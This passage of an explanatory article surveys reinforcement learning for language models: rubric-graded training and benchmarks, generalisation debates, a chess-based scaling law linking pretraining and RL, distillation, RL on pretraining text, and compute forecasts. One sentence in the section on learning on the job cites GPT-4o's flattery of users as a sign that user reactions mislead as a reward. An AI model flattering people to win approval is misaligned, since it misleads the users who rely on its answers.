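The most direct evidence for RL with rubrics is still the Scale Labs experiment on tool use, in which the training roughly doubled the share of tasks the model did well. For professional work, most available figures are scores of finished models, which don't show how much rubric-based RL contributed.

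Harvey, which makes software for law firms, publishes a benchmark of more than 1,200 legal tasks, each with a set of documents and a short request like one from a partner to a junior lawyer. Another language model grades the result against criteria written by experts, typically 56 per task. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria but met all of them on only 19.1% of tasks. At that rate, it misses about five criteria on a typical task. A reward based on the share of criteria met would give such an attempt about 0.9, even if it missed the clause that decided the case.

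OpenAI claims much better results for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company says the model passed more than twice as many tasks as Claude Fable 5.2 on another version of the legal benchmark, in which a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. The model also scored 6.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's internal test of consulting, finance and design projects, and OpenAI calls its writing more direct and specific. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product, and it had also trained the model to follow templates supplied by professionals.

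The judge model is another source of uncertainty. On DRACO, a set of 100 research questions with expert rubrics, changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of the systems stays the same. A judge that is always too strict might do little harm in GRPO, which only compares answers to the same question, but one that consistently misses certain errors would do more harm.

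In science, success varies greatly with the task. Former OpenAI researcher Andrew Ho puts GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on complex bioinformatics analyses at about 30%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Mythos 5.2 is the newer model, which may explain part of the difference.

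### Whether varied practice produces general ability

Optimists expect models that practice in enough varied environments to develop general problem-solving skills. As Dwarkesh Patel presents their case, models need far more practice than people do, but this hardly matters because developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of uses. They also argue that a model wouldn't have to keep training on the job if its context window could hold six months of experience at a company, because it could then learn the job within a single session.

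Robotics offers some evidence that the gains carry over. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it never explicitly trained the model to do. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out that the model practised on other robot tasks, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gain came from RL.

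A second robot test had more mixed results. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71 points out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra got 46. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. Grasping was the main problem. Some failures may come from the control software, since better software in another experiment raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from five attempts in ten to all ten.

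Sceptics consider such unevenness typical. Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, thinks language models generalise poorly and are inconsistent even in programming. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he blames missing data, because most economically important skills barely appear in existing datasets. He argues that watching an expert do a job well doesn't help enough, because nobody can tell whether a different approach would also have worked. He expects developers to spend more than $100 billion on collecting data. Ho is starting a business that sells datasets, so he would profit if he is right.

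Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that new models are becoming more specialised. He thinks they keep improving at programming and advanced mathematics while their language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. Olmo 3 Think's loss of factual recall during RL fits this pattern, but Hunt is only about 40% confident in his argument.

Chetan Rane, who heads work on RL environments at Scale AI, told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". He says developers' models are diverging as each company chooses which skills to train. Recent scores show some of this divergence. Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on business workflows but came last of the three on a programming test. Scale AI sells training environments, so it too benefits if every skill needs a separate one.

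Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in an interview that models may do worse when they serve longer contexts than they trained on, and Dwarkesh Patel sees this as another warning. He reasons that if practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, practice on office tasks probably won't prepare it to build a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

The controlled studies support a position between the two. Mathematics practice improves science and programming, which pure specialisation can't explain, but the effect is weak or inconsistent on tasks that need other skills. The robot scores show that a weak area can improve very quickly, but not whether the improvement came from general ability or from new training on robots.

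### Learning on the job

If training environments leave out much of a job, a model could learn the rest by doing the job. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a developer's compute goes to serving users, and complains that this use of compute does almost nothing to improve the model. Users' assignments would show which mistakes the model makes in practice and how particular organisations work. He wants developers to train this experience into the model's parameters, because a context window can't keep growing with every user and task.

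GRPO isn't suited to learning from real customer complaints, because each complaint gets only one reply, which leaves no group of attempts to compare. Users' reactions could serve as a reward, but they can mislead, as GPT-4o's flattery suggests.

So far, models have shown that they can learn from experience by keeping notes. In Artificial Analysis' robot test, each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before it faced unfamiliar rooms. The published scores don't show how much the practice helped. Keeping notes doesn't change a model's parameters, so what one copy learns about, say, a washing machine reaches other copies only if someone passes the notes on.

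## Whether reinforcement learning makes up for slower growth in text

If RL can replace further pretraining, a developer that runs out of text can put its compute into RL and keep improving its models. But RL may work better on stronger pretrained models, in which case a halt in pretraining would eventually hold RL back too. Testing this means varying both pretraining and RL and measuring how one affects the other, which would take an enormous amount of compute with large language models.

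Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. Their models have the same design as ordinary language models but read and write only chess moves, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Training followed the usual stages:

1. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in records of human games. They trained on roughly 200 million to 52 billion tokens.
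2. In supervised fine-tuning, they imitated chains of thought. Each one lists several ways the game could continue and ends with the best of them.
3. In RL, they solved chess puzzles by GRPO. An attempt earned a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

The team ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. No test position appeared in the training data.

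### One formula for both stages

Shen and colleagues summarise the results in a joint scaling law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves in one attempt after RL.
- L is the pretraining loss, measured on human games that the model has not seen.
- f(L) is the score after a reference amount of RL, C_ref, which they set at 10²⁰ FLOP.
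- C_RL is the compute used for RL.
- g(N, T) is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of pretraining tokens, T.

The formula uses a straight line instead of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used, because most of the chess runs were too short to level off.

Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very closely. By the fitted formula, a model with a loss of 0.52 solves 19% of the puzzles after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and one with a loss of 0.50 solves 24%. Ranking the models by pretraining loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by final score. The match between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. If RL could make up for weak pretraining, the match should have weakened as RL increased.

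RL also improved models faster when they had been pretrained on more games. Shen and colleagues refitted the formula, leaving out one model size at a time. Across these fits, pretraining on ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while making the model ten times larger added only 0.4 to 1.4 points.

The smallest models were trained with RL for long enough to show a ceiling on the share of puzzles they could solve. Across ten runs with 20 million parameters, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss generally had higher ceilings. This is the strongest evidence against RL fully making up for slower growth in text, because a model with a low ceiling can't catch up however much RL it gets, but it comes from a single model size.

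The formula predicted the results of runs left out of the fit with a typical error of about 2 points. The error rose to nearly 5 points when predicting the largest models' results from those of the smaller ones.

### When the text stops growing

Suppose a developer has used all its text and keeps its model the same size, so L, N and T stay fixed and only RL compute grows. The model scores 24% after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL and gains 5 points from each tenfold increase. A second developer has ten times as much text for a model of the same size, so its model scores 30% with the same RL compute and gains 7 points from each tenfold increase. These scores and slopes are invented, but the difference between the slopes is close to the fitted one.

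| RL compute (FLOP) | Score with fixed text | Score with ten times the text | Extra RL compute the first developer needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 24% | 30% | 16 times |
| 10²¹ | 29% | 37% | 40 times |
| 10²² | 34% | 44% | 100 times |

The first developer keeps improving and can reach any score in the table. But replacing the missing text takes more and more RL, and close to the ceiling RL can no longer replace it.

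The first developer could also enlarge its model, which lowers the loss and slightly speeds up RL, but the benefit is limited. *The data black hole at the center of AI* calculates from the published Chinchilla constants that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much text to reach the same loss. With the corrected constants, it would need about a seventh.

### How much of the compute should go to RL

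A developer with a fixed compute budget must divide it between improving the starting model and doing more RL. Shen and colleagues used their formula to compare about 400 ways of splitting each budget, for 13 model sizes and budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP. The predicted best share for RL rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does. In training runs with the smallest model, the best share rose from 5% to 32%.

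On small budgets, most of the compute should go to pretraining because extra RL doesn't make up for a weak pretrained model. As the budget grows, each further improvement in pretraining loss takes more compute, and RL becomes the better use of it. Splits a few percentage points away from the best one score almost as well.

These shares are measured in FLOP. If RL costs twice as much per FLOP as pretraining, as Epoch AI's midpoint estimates imply, 20% and 28% of the FLOP would be about 33% and 44% of the spending.

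The calculation also assumes that the supply of games can grow with the budget. A developer that had run out of text would have to give RL a larger share of compute than the formula recommends, because pretraining could no longer make good use of it. Commercial developers also have a reason to exceed the recommended share, since RL can teach skills that pretraining text hardly covers, such as working in a particular program. Those skills may be worth more than a slightly better score on tasks that both methods improve.

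The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the measure. Extra pretraining often improved pass@16 more than the same compute used for RL, and in the larger models RL left pass@16 almost unchanged or slightly lower.

### Which moves became more likely

Researchers can measure how RL changes the probability of every possible move in chess, because each position has a short list of legal moves. Shen and colleagues did this for a model with 50 million parameters, averaging over 128 chains of thought per puzzle before and after RL. If RL only sharpened the model's preferences, one rule that favours likely moves over unlikely ones should describe the change in every position, but such a rule fitted only moderately well.

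On easy puzzles, RL mostly made a right move more likely when it was already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, RL more often raised a right move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already favoured. In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and within 750 steps of RL the right move had become the most likely.

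This helps explain why pass@1 rose much more than pass@16. RL made some rare successes common, which raises both measures, but on other puzzles it made the model repeat a mistake more consistently. RL also led the model to consider more and better candidate moves in its chains of thought, but the model still struggled to find solutions that required looking more than five moves ahead.

### From chess to language models

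Shen and colleagues checked their main result on a language model with 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 versions at different points in pretraining. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. As in chess, versions with more pretraining improved faster during RL and scored higher after a given amount of it.

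The check used only one model size, so versions trained on more text had also used more compute. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, came closer to separating the effects of text and compute. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores on the MATH competition problems, but RL added no more than before. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining took less compute than enlarging the model, and it made the gain from RL substantially larger.

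RL can improve results on easy problems after little pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised the small model's pass@1 on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched fine-tuning followed by RL. But between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs did not improve. A fifth of the pretraining text was also high-quality mathematics, far more than usual, so a model trained on general text would probably need more pretraining before RL worked.

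The exact numbers from chess probably won't hold for large language models. A chess model doesn't need knowledge of the world, and a program can check every move. More data also helps more in chess, where doubling it removes about 38% of the loss caused by limited data, compared with 22% for text under the corrected Chinchilla formula. The chess results may therefore exaggerate how much a language model loses when its text stops growing. Reusing puzzles may also have lowered the ceilings, since there were only 62,300 for RL and the longest runs went through each one about 20 times.

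The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because two studies found the same direction in mathematics as well as chess. None of the models tested had more than 4 billion parameters.

### Training other models on the reasoning

RL also produces text that can be used for training. In a process called distillation, developers train other models on the chains of thought that a reasoning model writes, as they did with Olmo 3 Think.

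Reinforcement learning can produce a lot of text. If a developer generated 128 rollouts of 10,000 tokens for each of 5 million problems, it would have 6.4 trillion tokens, about a fifth of what MAI-Base-1 used in pretraining. But 128 solutions to one problem are much less varied than 128 documents, and they contain few facts that the model hadn't already learned.

DeepSeek distilled DeepSeek-R1 into several smaller models by training them on its reasoning traces. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, tested one with 14 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 68.9% when it reasoned first and 48.4% when it answered directly. Without reasoning, it predicted the next token of mathematical text no better than Qwen2.5-14B, the model it was built from (41.6% right, compared with 41.9%, on tokens that are not obvious). Training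 on the traces seems to have taught the model a method that it has to write out, without improving its prediction of text as more pretraining would.

Distillation also spreads gains between companies. Dwarkesh Patel argues that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months because anyone can collect training data from a public model's answers, while training tricks are harder to copy. Published methods such as DeepSeek's must also have helped open models keep up. But the company with the best model has no stronger model to distill, so its next improvement has to come from its own RL or pretraining.

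Developers could also put reasoning traces into pretraining. Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens from the mix that Olmo 3 used late in pretraining, which includes some reasoning traces. Their experiment doesn't show whether the traces or the human-written mathematics made RL more effective. MAI-Thinking-1 became a strong reasoning model without such traces, so they aren't necessary.

### Using RL to predict text

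Another approach applies RL to ordinary documents. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, the model writes a chain of thought before it predicts the next token of a document, and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct. Every document then provides checkable tasks, so nobody has to write problems or rubrics.

Dong and colleagues tried this on 4,428 competition problems with their solutions, starting from the same distilled model. They trained only on tokens that a small model found hard to predict:

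| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Next token right, not obvious | 41.6% | 45.1% |
| Next token right, hardest | 20.4% | 23.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, with reasoning | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), with reasoning | 36.1% | 39.0% |

Accuracy at predicting tokens rose steadily with compute up to the longest run, which lasted 1,200 steps. The trained model kept its lead after ordinary RL on questions with checkable answers, scoring 58.3% versus the original model's 52.7%.

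The method uses very little text but a lot of compute. With eight rollouts of 1,000 tokens each, and eight FLOP per parameter per token for generating and training, learning from one token of text takes 64,000 FLOP per parameter, compared with six in ordinary pretraining. Dong and colleagues' main run trained on only about 256,000 positions in the text, roughly the number of tokens in two novels. A developer would have enough compute to use the method on only a small, well-chosen part of its text.

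Their starting model had also already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so it is unclear whether the method would help a base model. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, raised this objection and tested a related method on base models. Their reward compares the probability of the actual next token with and without the chain of thought:

r = ln p(with reasoning) − ln p(without reasoning)

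If reasoning raises the probability of the right token from 20% to 30%, the reward is 0.41. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the reward is −0.69. This reward gives credit for a chain of thought that makes the right token only somewhat more likely, unlike a reward of 1 or 0.

They applied the method to Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text, choosing one token at random from each document. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same text in the usual way. The table gives average scores on mathematics and science tests:

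| Extra pretraining | Straight afterwards | After identical fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary, on the same text | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| With RL | 36.0% | 42.5% |

The lead over ordinary pretraining shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6 after later training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the lead over the unmodified base model on science tests shrank even more, from 23 points to 6. The usual later training would apparently have produced much of the early gain anyway.

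The method still scored higher when ordinary pretraining got 35 times as much text to equalise the compute. Needing so much less text would be a great help to a developer short of it, but ordinary pretraining was a weak baseline here. It hardly raised the average score, and it lowered the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 50% to 42%. The result shows that RL can improve a small, well-trained model using text that no longer helps it through ordinary pretraining, but not that RL could replace trillions of tokens in a large model's training.

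### Whether the gains continue over repeated rounds

In principle, a developer could use RL to produce better reasoning, train a new model on that reasoning, and repeat the cycle. None of these studies of RL on pretraining text tested that. Bansal and colleagues applied RL to unfinished base models but didn't resume pretraining afterwards, and the other two teams ran their method once.

Microsoft AI's repeated self-distillation during the training of MAI-Thinking-1 comes closest. Scores kept rising each time RL resumed, but the new gains came from more RL and better pretraining, while the saved rollouts preserved earlier gains.

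A model can run out of things to learn from rounds of this kind. Suppose it always solves 300 of 1,000 problems, sometimes solves 200 and never solves the other 500. The first round can teach it to solve the 200 reliably. A second round helps only if the model now sometimes solves some of the remaining 500, or if the developer finds new problems that it sometimes solves. A new model trained to imitate the old one's solutions also inherits their reduced variety, unless the developer mixes in other text.

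### Forecasts and what they assume

The most optimistic forecast is that models will learn mainly from their own experience, a view Shen and colleagues associate with *Welcome to the era of experience* (2025) by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Its best-known precedent is AlphaZero, which learned chess in 2017 entirely by playing against itself. An earlier Go program, AlphaGo, began by imitating human games, and AlphaZero became stronger than AlphaGo without them. So human data isn't necessary for excellent chess, though it helped every model in the chess experiment.

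Learning from experience alone is much harder in language than in chess. Two chess programs that move at random will sometimes produce a winner, so they have results to learn from at the start. A language model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Shen and colleagues therefore consider learning from experience alone impractical for language models at present. Experience could still provide most of the later progress if pretraining gives the model a good enough start, but this assumes that developers can build tasks for most kinds of valuable work.

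Interconnects made the more modest forecast that developers would pretrain new models less often and run RL for longer. They could then release improved versions more often by taking a model partway through RL and adding safety training. OpenAI's reported use of one base model from o1 to the GPT-5 series fits this forecast well. The article expressed more doubt about using RL on tasks that take hours or days to score. It noted that OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, seems to have learned the individual steps through RL and to combine them through prompting and longer running times.

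Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. His argument assumes that pretraining is slowing, that RL needs far more compute than pretraining for the same gain, and that longer answers are too expensive to make up the difference. He estimates that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take about 100,000 times today's total training compute. If he is right, companies no longer have a way to improve models mainly through a one-time training cost. His forecast depends heavily on his estimate of RL's efficiency, which is based on little data.

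One reply to Ord is that RL matters even if it scales slowly, because it can keep using compute after the text has run out. This suggests that progress will continue, but more slowly. If RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, as Ord assumes, fourfold yearly growth in RL compute is equivalent to 1.6-fold growth in pretraining compute. If it needs only one and a half times as many, it is equivalent to 2.5-fold growth. Both figures assume that pretraining could otherwise have kept pace with the fourfold growth, and that the supply of good tasks keeps up with the compute.

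According to the same reply, money may run short before text does. Training compute grew about twelvefold every two years from 2022 to 2026, while its cost grew sixfold. Companies might sustain that pace for another two or three years, after which growth in compute would depend mostly on cheaper chips. A slowdown around 2028 would not prove that a shortage of text was the cause, since pretraining and RL would both be short of compute.

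All these forecasts assume that models will keep needing as much data as they do now. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, and MAI-Base-1 trained on 150,000 times as many. A training method that closed even part of this gap would make the existing text last far longer. According to Interconnects, such breakthroughs are possible but impossible to predict.
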